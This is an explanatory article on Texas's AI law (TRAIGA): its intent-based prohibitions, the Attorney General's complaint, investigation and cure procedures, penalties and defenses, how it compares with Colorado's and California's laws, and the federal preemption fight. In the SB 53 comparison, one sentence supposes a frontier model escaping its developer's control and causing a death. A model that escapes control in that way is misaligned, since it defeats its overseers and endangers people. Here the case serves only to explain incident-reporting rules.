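# Texas's AI law (TRAIGA): enforcement by the Attorney General and its reception across the United States

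## What the Act forbids and how the Attorney General can enforce it

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA, or the Act), a 2025 state law, bans a short list of intentional misuses of AI, requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they use AI, and lets only the state's Attorney General take violators to court. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican from Southlake, wrote it as House Bill 149 after a broader draft of his had stalled, and Senator Charles Schwertner of Georgetown sponsored it in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025). The House passed the bill 146–3 on April 23, 2025, the Senate passed an amended version 31–0 on May 23, and the House accepted the amendments 121–17 on May 30. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on June 22,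 with a message from his office about the moratorium on state AI laws then before Congress, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

The Texas Attorney General is the state's elected chief lawyer, who represents it in court and enforces many of its consumer laws. The law firm Locke Lord (2016) wrote that in those consumer cases the Attorney General typically acts as complainant, adviser, litigator and client at once. Cases under the Act are civil. The Attorney General can ask a court for a civil penalty, which is money a violator pays to the state without a criminal conviction, or for an injunction, which is a court order to stop or start doing something.

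A person harmed by a violation receives none of the penalty money and cannot sue under the Act, which gives no private right of action. Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, told The Texas Tribune that laws of this kind need citizens' lawsuits to be enforced effectively. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, who testified for the bill, praised it for sparing industry "a litigious hellscape".

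The Act preempts, or overrides, every city and county rule "regarding the use of artificial intelligence systems". According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, a website that republishes law firms' notes, this includes even local rules on matters the Act doesn't address. Federal law can likewise preempt state law, including the Act.

### The prohibitions

The Act's rules on misuse and enforcement are now chapter 552 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, titled *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (Texas Legislature, 2025). They apply to developers, who make AI systems offered in Texas, and to deployers, who put such systems into use there. An AI system is any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) thinks this definition covers grammar checkers and recommendation algorithms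 as well as chatbots.

| Section | Who must obey | Forbidden conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.052 | Anyone | Developing or deploying AI to incite or encourage self-harm, harm to others or crime | "Intentionally aims" |
| 552.055 | Anyone | Developing or deploying AI to impair rights under the US Constitution | "Sole intent" |
| 552.056 | Anyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Developing or deploying AI to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class | "Intent" |
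| 552.057(1) | Anyone | Developing or distributing AI to make or spread child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes | "Sole intent" |
| 552.057(2) | Anyone | Developing or distributing AI that holds sexual text conversations while posing as a child | "Intentionally" |
| 552.053 | Government bodies | Social scoring: rating people by behavior or traits in ways that can lead to unjustified treatment or infringe their rights | "Intent" to assign a score |
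| 552.054 | Government bodies | Identifying individuals from biometric data or from images gathered online, without consent, where the gathering would infringe their rights | "For the purpose of" |

"Sole intent" is a much narrower standard than "intent". Under the sole-intent sections, Mondaq explains, the harm must be the only reason a company created or adopted the system. A company that sells a general image generator, knowing that some customers will make illegal deepfakes with it, has other purposes and so falls outside section 552.057(1). The ban on discrimination requires only intent, so a company can violate it even if it also had other motives.

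Intent to discriminate is still hard to prove. A disparate impact is a worse outcome for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it, and under section 552.056(c) it "is not sufficient by itself" to show intent. If a tenant-screening system rejects older applicants twice as often as younger ones, that statistic alone does not prove a violation. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that it could still serve as evidence alongside something else, such as an email about keeping older tenants out. Mondaq points out that because the offense is developing or deploying a system with the forbidden intent, a company could commit it without ever discriminating against anybody.

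The discrimination ban has two exceptions. It does not apply to the insurance business of insurers already subject to other statutes on unfair discrimination or unfair practices. Federally insured banks count as compliant if they follow all state and federal banking laws.

TRAIGA's biometric section concerns government bodies, but subsection (c) makes any violation of section 503.001 a violation of this section too. Section 503.001 is the state's older law on the capture or use of biometric identifiers (CUBI), which restricts businesses that collect fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry for commercial purposes without consent. Read literally, subsection (c) lets the Attorney General use chapter 552 against a private company that breaks CUBI, and it contains no intent requirement of its own. TRAIGA also loosened CUBI by exempting biometric data in AI training unless someone uses the system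 to identify a specific individual.

The disclosure duties do not depend on intent either. A government agency must tell consumers, before or during the interaction, that they are interacting with an AI system, even if that is obvious. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language, and a link to a web page is enough. Health care providers, including private ones, must tell patients about AI used in their care no later than the day the service begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Based on the bill's legislative history, Norton Rose Fulbright suggests that a line in the intake forms may be enough. However, that permission appears in the House committee's summary of its own draft, not in the enacted section.

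### From complaint to lawsuit

Enforcement is meant to start with a complaint from the public. The Attorney General must keep an online form through which a "consumer" can report a violation. The Act defines a consumer as a Texas resident acting in an individual or household context, not a commercial or employment one, so it is doubtful whether a rejected job applicant may use the form. But the discrimination ban covers any protected class and does not use the word "consumer", so Mondaq goes too far in concluding that employees and job applicants get no protection at all.

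After a complaint arrives through the form, the Attorney General may issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit. It can seek eight kinds of information:

- the system's purpose, intended use, deployment context and benefits
- the type of data behind its programming or training
- the categories of data it takes as inputs
- the outputs it produces
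- the metrics by which the company evaluates it
- its known limitations
- monitoring after deployment, and safeguards for users
- any other relevant documentation "reasonably necessary" for the investigation

A "high-level description" is enough for four of these (purpose, inputs, outputs and monitoring). The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* reports that the House committee struck "high-level" from the bill, but the final text includes it. The concession is limited because the catch-all at the end of the list lets the Attorney General ask for more.

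The procedure comes from section 15.10 of the same code, which the Texas Legislature wrote for antitrust cases in 1983. A demand must describe the conduct under investigation and name the statute at issue. The recipient has 20 days, or until the demand's deadline if that comes sooner, to ask a court to narrow the demand or set it aside. The court presumes that the Attorney General acted in good faith. Outsiders generally cannot see the material without the producer's consent, though the Attorney General can use it in court. Anyone who hides or falsifies documents to evade a demand commits a misdemeanor, punishable by a fine of up to $5,000, up to a year in county jail, or both. Partnerships and sole proprietorships with gross income of $5 million a year or less do not have to produce documents.

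If the Attorney General concludes that a company has violated the Act, the Attorney General must send it a written notice identifying the provisions at issue. This starts a 60-day cure period, during which the Attorney General cannot sue, even for an injunction. The company avoids a suit over that violation if, within the 60 days, it fixes the problem and sends a written statement that it has done so, has supplied documents showing how, and has changed its internal policies to prevent further violations. An earlier version also required the company to notify the new Texas Artificial Intelligence Council and, where feasible, the person who complained. Lawmakers dropped both requirements, so a complainant may never learn what happened.

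Norton Rose Fulbright doubts that 60 days is long enough for a deployer that must alter a system another company built. In that case, the notice is in effect an order to switch the system off.

A company that does not cure an alleged violation can expect a lawsuit seeking penalties, an injunction and the state's legal and investigative costs. It can ask for an expedited hearing if it believes in good faith that it did nothing wrong. Once a court has found a violation, the Attorney General may recommend further action to any state agency that licenses the violator. The agency can suspend or revoke the license, or impose a penalty of up to $100,000, only after such a recommendation.

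### What a violation costs

The court sets the penalty within fixed ranges:

- $10,000 to $12,000 for each curable violation, or for each breach of a cure statement
- $80,000 to $200,000 for each uncurable violation
- $2,000 to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues

A hypothetical company deploys a tenant-screening system to keep out applicants of one religion, and the system rejects 500 of them. The Attorney General sends notice on March 1 and cannot sue before April 30, the 60th day after the notice. The company has until the end of April 29 to cure and to deliver its statement, but does neither. If the court treats each rejection as a curable violation, the penalty is $5 million to $6 million. If the court treats each one as uncurable, the penalty is $40 million to $100 million.

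With daily penalties included, the total for a single uncurable violation that continues for 30 days runs from $140,000 ($80,000 plus 30 times $2,000) to $1.4 million ($200,000 plus 30 times $40,000). This assumes that a court would add the daily amounts to the base penalty, which is the natural reading, though the Act is not explicit.

The Act also does not explain how to count violations. Capriglione, the bill's sponsor, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that penalties apply per violation, much as they did under Illinois's biometric privacy law before its 2024 reform. His example was an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denies coverage to 5,000 homeowners and could be liable for every denial. At the curable rate, that would be $50 million to $60 million. The example fits the Act poorly because insurers are largely exempt from the discrimination ban and a wrongful denial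 without intent breaks no prohibition. A defendant could also argue that section 552.056 forbids a company to "develop or deploy" a system with a discriminatory purpose, and that a company deploying one system has arguably done that once, however many people the system turned away. On that count, the tenant-screening company would owe $10,000 to $12,000, a five-hundredth of its penalty under Capriglione's reading. His view as sponsor carries some weight, but a court will have to choose between the two readings.

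The Act also leaves "uncurable" undefined. Norton Rose Fulbright observes that a company could call any violation curable, since engineers can always rewrite software given enough time, but that courts are unlikely to accept an argument that would make the word meaningless. The test might be how severe the harm is or how long a fix would take. A suicide that a chatbot encouraged seems clearly uncurable and a missing disclosure notice seems easy to cure, but most cases will fall somewhere between.

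The Attorney General has to sue and win to collect a penalty. The bill Capriglione introduced let the Attorney General assess an administrative fine, but the House committee replaced the fine with a civil penalty, according to the Texas Legislature's analysis. The IAPP article also describes the penalty as an administrative fine, which fits the bill as introduced but not the Act.

### How far the defenses go

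Every defendant starts with a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, so a court assumes the defendant was careful until the state proves otherwise. The introduced bill gave this presumption only to companies that complied with their duties, but the committee removed that condition. It is unclear how much the presumption helps defendants, because nothing else in chapter 552 requires reasonable care. The prohibitions depend on intent, and proof that a company meant to discriminate would seem to make how careful it was irrelevant.

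A defendant is not liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. This matters most to developers of general-purpose models, who cannot control every customer. A defendant is also not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback from another person who believes a violation has occurred, testing (including red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws), following a state agency's guidelines, or an internal review.

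Under the enacted text, a company that finds a violation through its own internal review has a defense if it also substantially complies with a recognized framework for managing AI risks. One option is the generative AI supplement to the voluntary framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company that complies but finds no violation has no defense under this provision, and one that finds the problem through testing doesn't need to follow a framework. Mondaq reads the provision the same way, but lawyers often read it more broadly. *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation*, by Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues at the law firm Skadden (2025), lists substantial compliance with the NIST supplement as a separate way to qualify for the defense.

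The self-discovery defense is generous in other ways. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that it has no deadline for fixing what the company finds. On a literal reading, an angry customer's email could count as "feedback" from a person who believes that a violation has occurred. The defense also fits oddly with a law about intent, since a company rarely learns its own intent through testing. It makes more sense for a large firm where one team did something the others didn't know about.

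The Attorney General cannot seek a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed, but could in theory still seek an injunction against a developer who is building a prohibited system. Companies can test products for up to 36 months in a regulatory "sandbox", a program that suspends some licensing and other rules, but the prohibitions in chapter 552 still apply there.

### Investigating without a complaint

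The Act took effect on January 1, 2026, but section 8 gave the Attorney General until September 1, 2026, to post the complaint form. Section 9 loosened that deadline by excusing state agencies from any duty in the Act for which lawmakers had not specifically appropriated money, and the bill itself appropriated none. According to the Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025), the Attorney General's office estimated it would need 12 more staff, $4 million a year for outside experts, and about $4.1 million in one-time technology spending, part of it for the form.

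A separate statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* (2026), also requires the Attorney General's office to set up a web page for AI complaints. Section 9 covers only duties in TRAIGA itself, so it does not excuse this one. The office's complaint page, *Here's what you need to know before you file a complaint*, lists AI complaints under its privacy form.

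The delay matters because the power to demand information may depend on the form. Cruz Melendez and colleagues read the Act as letting the Attorney General investigate only violations that a consumer has reported. Mondaq calls the point unclear. The relevant sentence begins "If the attorney general receives a complaint through the online mechanism", which favors the narrow reading. A comparison with the state's data privacy law also favors it. That law uses the same section 15.10 procedures but allows a demand whenever the Attorney General has "reasonable cause to believe" that someone is breaking it, as FindLaw's *Texas Business and Commerce Code § 541.153* (2024) shows. Lawmakers had already written the wider power into that law but did not include it in this one. In favor of a broader reading, the sentence lacks the word "only", and the Act instructs courts to construe it broadly. The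 narrow reading looks stronger. If it is right, the Attorney General could not issue demands under the Act until the form was open.

The Attorney General can also sue under TRAIGA over violations discovered while investigating under other state laws, according to Cruz Melendez and colleagues. The most useful of these laws is the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's general consumer protection law. In *Texas v. PFLAG Inc.*, the Texas Supreme Court upheld the Attorney General's authority to issue demands for documents under the DTPA, as Kelley Drye's *AG Watch* (2026) reported. The court's opinion, posted on the Texas Courts website, explains that a demand can go to anyone the office believes has documents relevant to its investigation, whether or not a lawsuit is pending. A DTPA investigation has to concern a possible deceptive practice, such as false advertising about what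 an AI product can do. But TRAIGA doesn't require the office to issue a demand under TRAIGA itself before sending a notice of violation, so evidence from a DTPA investigation could support a notice that starts the 60-day period.

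## How commentators compared the Act with Colorado's and California's laws

Most lawyers who wrote about TRAIGA in mid-2025 compared it with Colorado's 2024 AI law and with Capriglione's first draft, which had borrowed heavily from Colorado's. They did not compare it with California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, because Governor Gavin Newsom did not sign SB 53 until September 2025.

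### The draft that followed Colorado

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which lawyers usually call the Colorado AI Act, targeted "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful "differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of their age, race, disability or another protected trait. Because the definition included "impact", it covered unintended results. The law applied to "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, insurance and similar matters. Their developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination.

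The Texas Legislature's draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, which circulated before any bill was filed, repeated Colorado's definition almost word for word. Capriglione narrowed the definition before filing *H.B. No. 1709* in December 2024. The filed version dropped "differential treatment or impact" and referred only to discrimination that already violated state or federal law.

The rest of HB 1709 followed Colorado's law closely. It imposed the same duty of reasonable care and required deployers to complete an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a substantial change to the system. Each assessment had to cover eight points. Seven match Colorado's seven almost word for word, and the eighth is cybersecurity.

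HB 1709 was stricter in some ways than the Colorado law it was modeled on. It covered decisions about parole, utilities, transportation and voting, and it gave duties to companies that merely distributed a high-risk system. It also banned any system "capable of producing" child pornography or illegal sexual deepfakes, which on a literal reading would have outlawed many general image generators. But it exempted small businesses, and it counted an AI output as a "substantial factor" only if the output weighed more than anything else in the decision, while Colorado's law required only that the output assist the decision and be capable of changing it.

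Business groups had already criticized this design in Colorado. The Colorado Technology Association called the state's bill "vague and very broad". The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that people cannot always pinpoint what makes an AI system's results discriminatory or who is responsible. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but warned about its effect on the industry.

Federal politics may also have influenced the Texas bill. Davis Polk's *Texas governor signs Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) connects the narrowing of the bill to President Trump's January 2025 executive order against "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" for AI companies. The dates fit, since the narrower bill appeared in March, but the law firm cites no Texas lawmaker who gave the order as a reason.

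### What HB 149 dropped, and what it left behind

As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* contained no high-risk category, duty of care, annual assessments or duty to report discrimination to the Attorney General. It introduced the intent standard, under which a violation requires proof that the company intended the forbidden result. It also doubled the cure period from 30 days to 60 and cut the penalty for an ordinary uncured violation from $50,000–$100,000 to $10,000–$12,000.

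The introduced bill still let consumers appeal harmful AI decisions. It also barred online platforms from using AI to block or demonetize users over their political speech. Neither provision is in the final Act.

Some of the Act's odder features are left over from an earlier draft, HB 1709. Colorado imposed a duty of reasonable care and presumed that a company had met it if the company had done the required paperwork. HB 1709 copied both the duty and the presumption. HB 149, the enacted bill, deleted the duty but kept the presumption. The law firm Moore & Van Allen describes the presumption as a benefit for companies that comply with NIST's framework, but the Act does not make it conditional on compliance.

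The defense for companies that discover their own violations also comes from Colorado's law, which offered it only to a company that found the violation, cured it and followed a recognized risk framework. The Texas version is so loose because it drops the cure requirement and applies the framework requirement only to internal reviews.

Much of the impact assessment's content also reappears in the list of information that the Attorney General can demand after a complaint. Companies no longer have to write these descriptions in advance, but they may have to produce them by a deadline.

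HB 1709 allowed the Attorney General to issue a demand on "reasonable cause to believe" that someone was violating the law. HB 149 replaced that standard with the receipt of a complaint through the online form. The change bears on whether the Attorney General needs a complaint before issuing a demand, because it is hard to argue that the broader power was left out by accident.

### Colorado's replacement and California's SB 53

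Colorado's 2024 law never took effect. Lawmakers postponed it from February 1 to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that Elon Musk's company xAI then sued to block it, and that a federal court suspended enforcement on April 27. On May 14 Polis signed *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which replaces the 2024 law from January 1, 2027. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) noted that xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law, but on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the start date.

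Colorado's replacement law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) points out. The law instead focuses on telling people when an automated tool influenced an important decision about them and letting them challenge the result.

California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, took effect on the same day as TRAIGA. It concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers of such models must publish a framework for managing these risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. SB 53 also requires reports of critical safety incidents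 and protects employees who raise safety concerns.

| | Texas (TRAIGA) | Colorado, 2024 law (never in force) | Colorado, from 2027 | California (SB 53) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of any AI system; government agencies; health care providers | Developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Developers and deployers of tools that materially influence important decisions | Developers of frontier models, with most duties on the largest |
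| What triggers liability | A forbidden intent, or a missing notice | Lack of reasonable care, or missing assessments and notices | Missing documentation, notices, explanations or reviews | Failing to publish or follow a framework, failing to report, false statements |
| Duties before any harm | Notices by agencies and health care providers | Risk program, annual assessments, notices | Documentation, records, notices | Safety framework, report on each new model |
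| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $200,000 per uncurable violation, plus up to $40,000 a day | Generally $20,000 per violation | Generally $20,000 per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Right to cure | 60 days | No notice period, but a cure could support a defense | 60 days where a cure is possible, until 2030 | None |
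| Private suits | None | None | No new right to sue | Only by whistleblowers |

Colorado's new cure period protects companies less than the Texas one. Colorado's Attorney General decides whether a cure is possible and can skip the period if a company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. Starting in 2028, the office must also report each year how many suits it filed and how many cure periods it offered, which TRAIGA does not require. Neither state planned for much enforcement. Colorado appropriated $46,190, enough for two-fifths of a position, and Texas appropriated nothing.

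### One hiring tool under each law

An employer uses an AI tool, trained on records of past hires, to screen 1,000 applicants over 50 and 1,000 younger ones. The tool rejects 850 of the older applicants and 700 of the younger, a difference nobody intended.

This employer has not violated TRAIGA, because the disparity cannot prove intent by itself and there is no other evidence of intent. Moore & Van Allen goes further, concluding that the Act does not apply to employment at all, but like Mondaq it overlooks that the discrimination ban is not limited to consumers. The answer could change if the employer noticed the pattern and kept the tool because of it. If the employer kept the tool despite the pattern, the case would be harder, since knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. The rejected applicants might still have claims under ordinary employment discrimination law.

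Under Colorado's 2024 law, the same numbers could have been evidence of algorithmic discrimination. The employer would not have been automatically liable, because its duty was to use reasonable care. If it had assessed the tool, reviewed it every year and given applicants the required notices, it would have been presumed to have used reasonable care. An employer that had never checked the tool would have had difficulty defending itself. An employer that discovered the tool had caused algorithmic discrimination would also have had to notify Colorado's Attorney General within 90 days.

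Colorado's new law does not make the disparity itself a violation. It does expressly protect job applicants, and it requires the employer to:

- tell applicants, before the tool influences a decision, that it will do so
- explain the tool's role in plain language within 30 days of a rejection
- offer, on request, a way to correct wrong data and a review by a trained person with power to overrule the tool, as far as is "commercially reasonable"

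An older applicant could use that explanation to bring a claim under Colorado's existing discrimination laws, whereas a Texas applicant may never learn that an AI tool was involved. In a Colorado case, the new law divides fault between the employer and the tool's developer, and it voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

SB 53 does not cover the hiring tool, even if it runs on a frontier model, because unfair rejections are not a catastrophic risk. California handles such tools through other rules, including privacy regulations on automated decisions that also start on January 1, 2027, as Zweifel-Keegan notes.

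California's SB 53 is the relevant law when a frontier model fails dangerously. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone dies, the developer must report the incident to the state within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of more deaths or serious injuries. The state can also seek a penalty if a large developer broke its own published framework. TRAIGA requires neither a framework nor an incident report. Under the Texas law, a developer that tried to make its model safe had no forbidden intent, and it is not liable for a customer's misuse. The Texas Attorney General would have a case only if the developer had built the model for a prohibited purpose, such as encouraging violence.

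### A new model, or a retreat?

The lawyers all assessed TRAIGA with Colorado's 2024 law in mind, and they differed mainly in emphasis. Cruz Melendez and colleagues called Texas the second state, after Colorado, to enact an omnibus AI law. Colorado's law never took effect, so the Texas Act was the first of the two to take effect. In June 2025, Davis Polk stressed how much lawmakers had given up and called the Act "a significant departure" from the 2024 bill.

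Moore & Van Allen called the Act "A Conservative State's Answer to AI Governance". The firm wrote that Texas took its list of prohibited uses and its testing sandbox from the European Union's AI Act, its focus on both developers and deployers from Colorado, and its support for innovation from Trump's policies. It found that most private companies remain "largely unencumbered".

In *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Tech Policy Press, July 17, 2025), Ferraro and Saber see in the Act "something of a middle path" that other states might follow. They argue that the Act makes it easy to investigate companies but hard to punish them. They imagine a Texan who complains that a chatbot censors speech in violation of the First Amendment. Based on that one unsworn complaint, the Attorney General could demand documents from both the company offering the chatbot and the developer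 of the underlying model. The complaint would probably fail, because the First Amendment restricts governments, not private companies, but both companies would still have to answer the demand or ask a court to set it aside.

Colorado adopted only part of the Texas design in its 2026 law, which has a 60-day cure period and no duty to prevent discrimination, but does not make liability depend on intent. New York chose a law closer to California's, the RAISE Act, which was awaiting the governor's decision when Ferraro and Saber wrote. It will require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

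In practice, Colorado's enforcement may still resemble Texas's for a while. When its Attorney General's office issued draft rules in October 2026, it promised to focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the promise does not bind future enforcement decisions. The objection has merit because a Colorado Attorney General can drop the policy at any time, whereas only the Legislature can remove the intent standard in Texas.

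### Arguments over the intent standard

The most serious criticism of the intent standard is that it does not address the problem lawmakers set out to solve. The Texas Legislature's analysis of HB 149 cites testimony that unchecked AI systems "may inadvertently" compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make harmful mistakes, but a ban on intentional discrimination does not cover inadvertent bias. Consumer and labor groups, including Consumer Reports, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the AFL-CIO, had backed Colorado's 2024 law because it offered people basic protections and some transparency, and several wanted to add independent audits. TRAIGA requires neither assessments nor audits from private companies.

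Defenders of an intent standard reply that liability for unintended disparities can push companies to distort accurate systems. In his December 2025 executive order, Trump made this argument against Colorado's 2024 law, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results. That was overstated, since the law required reasonable care, not equal outcomes. Still, a cautious company might have adjusted its results to avoid litigation.

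Intent is also difficult to prove when the company writes most of the evidence. Ferraro and Saber advise developers and deployers to record each system's intended purposes to protect themselves against accusations. Such a record is easy to produce and would be hard for the state to rebut. But the Attorney General can also demand other relevant documents, and internal emails may contradict the official record.

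Another objection is that the Act adds little to existing law. Writing for employers in *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be Texas* (2025), Fisher Phillips expected no significant new burdens. Texas law already prohibited intentional discrimination, so in the firm's view the Act merely clarifies that using AI is no excuse. Cruz Melendez and colleagues likewise observe that child pornography and several other targets of the Act were illegal with or without AI. But they also describe the Act as a new way for the Attorney General to enforce those laws and seek financial penalties. These enforcement powers are a real addition, though a modest one for anyone who hoped for new rights.

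Moore & Van Allen was surprised that the 60-day cure period seems to apply even to discrimination and to systems that create child sexual abuse material. However, the period delays only the Attorney General's civil suit under TRAIGA, so prosecutors can still bring charges under existing criminal law before it ends.

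## The Act in the dispute over federal preemption, 2025 to 2026

On May 22, 2025, the US House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI laws. The Texas Senate passed HB 149 the next day without a dissenting vote. The moratorium would have displaced most of the Act. It made exceptions for laws that treat AI like any other technology and for measures that make AI easier to deploy, so the Act's testing sandbox might have survived. The Act's prohibitions apply only to AI, so the Attorney General probably could not have enforced them until 2035.

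In the Senate, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal money. A state could still regulate AI, but it would lose funding from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which has $42.45 billion to extend internet service. Government Technology, a trade magazine, put Texas's share at $3.3 billion.

### Abbott signs, with a condition

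Governor Abbott also faced pressure from the right to veto HB 149. Free-market groups such as the R Street Institute argued that it would hinder the development of AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Texas Gov. Abbott Signs AI Measure to Prevent Potential Abuse* (2025). In his June 22 message on the bill, Abbott wrote that he was signing it because it was unclear what federal law would say. If federal law barred state enforcement, he would instruct executive agencies to "take action necessary to ensure federal funding will not be compromised".

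Uncertainty about the moratorium gave Abbott a reason to sign HB 149, because the Texas Legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years. If he had vetoed the bill and the moratorium had then failed, Texas would have had to wait until 2027 for another bill, unless he called a special session.

Abbott's instruction would have had less effect than it might seem, because Texans elect their Attorney General separately and the governor cannot order that office to drop a case. Abbott could have told licensing agencies not to punish violators, but only the Attorney General could have decided to stop suing under chapter 552.

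Nine days later, on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium from the budget bill. Cruz had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, but she withdrew her support, and he voted with the majority.

Some commentators took the signing as a statement of independence. National Law Review's *Texas AI Governance Law Signed by Governor* (2025) called it "a declaration that states will continue to legislate" unless Congress stopped them. That reading plays down Abbott's message, which gave federal funding priority over the Act. *Historic moment* (2025), an online notice of the signing, celebrated the Act as the first comprehensive AI law in a "red" (Republican-led) state. Whether it was the first depends on what counts as comprehensive. IAPP's *Governor signs Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* listed Texas as the fourth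 state with a cross-sector AI law, and Utah, one of the first three, is also Republican-led.

### Executive Order 14365

After further attempts in Congress stalled, President Trump turned to his own agencies, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, three weeks before TRAIGA took effect. A photograph published with Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) shows Cruz standing beside him at the signing.

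An executive order cannot void a state law. This one, printed as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), instead gives federal agencies a series of tasks:

- The Justice Department must set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. The list must include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the Constitution.
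- Commerce must also make states with laws on that list ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after states have paid for new networks, as far as federal law allows.
- All agencies must consider whether to deny discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, must explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
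- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models once the Commerce list is out.
- White House advisers must draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, and state governments' own purchase and use of AI, but section 8(b) applies these exemptions only to the draft law for Congress. Nothing in the order stops the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one as onerous.

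Texas had substantial money at stake. Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) reported that the state had approval to spend $1.27 billion of its $3.3 billion on networks. That leaves about $2 billion. Broadband Breakfast, a trade news site, said only that Texas expected to have more than $1 billion left.

### Which parts of the Act look exposed

The only state law the order names is Colorado's 2024 AI Act. Measured against the order's criteria, most of the Texas Act looks safe:

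| Part of the Act | Exempt from the draft law for Congress? | Exposure to the order's other measures |
|---|---|---|
| Notices by government agencies, and limits on government social scoring and biometric identification | Mostly, as state government use of AI | Low |
| AI made to produce child pornography or to hold sexual conversations while posing as a child | Yes, as child safety | Low |
| AI made to produce sexual deepfakes of adults | No | Low, because of the sole-intent standard |
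| AI meant to discriminate unlawfully | No | Low, because unintended disparities are not enough |
| AI meant to encourage self-harm, violence or crime | Only where it protects children | Low to moderate, because it limits speech |
| Notices by health care providers | No | Moderate, as compelled disclosure |
| The Attorney General's demands for information | No | Moderate, as compelled disclosure |

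The order's main objection to Colorado's law, that it might force AI models to produce false results, does not apply to Texas, because a developer never has to change an accurate output to comply with the Texas ban.

Texas is more vulnerable on compelled disclosure. A hospital that has to tell patients it uses AI could argue that the state is forcing it to speak, though courts have generally let states require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services. The Attorney General can demand more, including information about a system's training data and known limitations, but each demand is addressed to a particular company, which can ask a court to narrow it. California's SB 53 fits the order's description better because it requires every large frontier developer to publish a safety framework.

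The Justice Department could also argue that the Act interferes with interstate commerce, because it covers any company whose product Texans use, wherever the company is based. That argument would be difficult to win. Many state consumer laws have the same reach, and in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to strike down a California pork law merely because it affected farmers elsewhere.

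The order also lets the Commerce Department identify state laws that promote innovation. Texas could nominate the Act's sandbox and its preemption of city and county AI rules, which keeps local rules from varying across the state.

### How each side used Texas

Supporters of preemption said that companies could not cope with a different AI law in every state. House Republicans Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy warned the Commerce Secretary about a "growing patchwork of conflicting state AI laws", citing Colorado's law and New York's RAISE Act (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). S&P Global Market Intelligence reported that they wanted both laws on the Commerce list.

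Texas is a poor example for that argument because a company that already avoids intentional discrimination does not need a separate Texas version of its product. The Act does require health care providers to give a notice and allow the Attorney General to ask a set of questions, but these burdens are small compared with the yearly assessments in Colorado's 2024 law.

Texas was a more useful example for opponents of the order. David Dunmoyer of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group that had supported HB 149, told Roll Call that there was "a lot of disappointment" in Texas. He said states felt punished for leading, and called the Texas law "a really good piece of legislation". His complaint carried weight because he shared the administration's dislike of rules that require companies to complete paperwork before operating.

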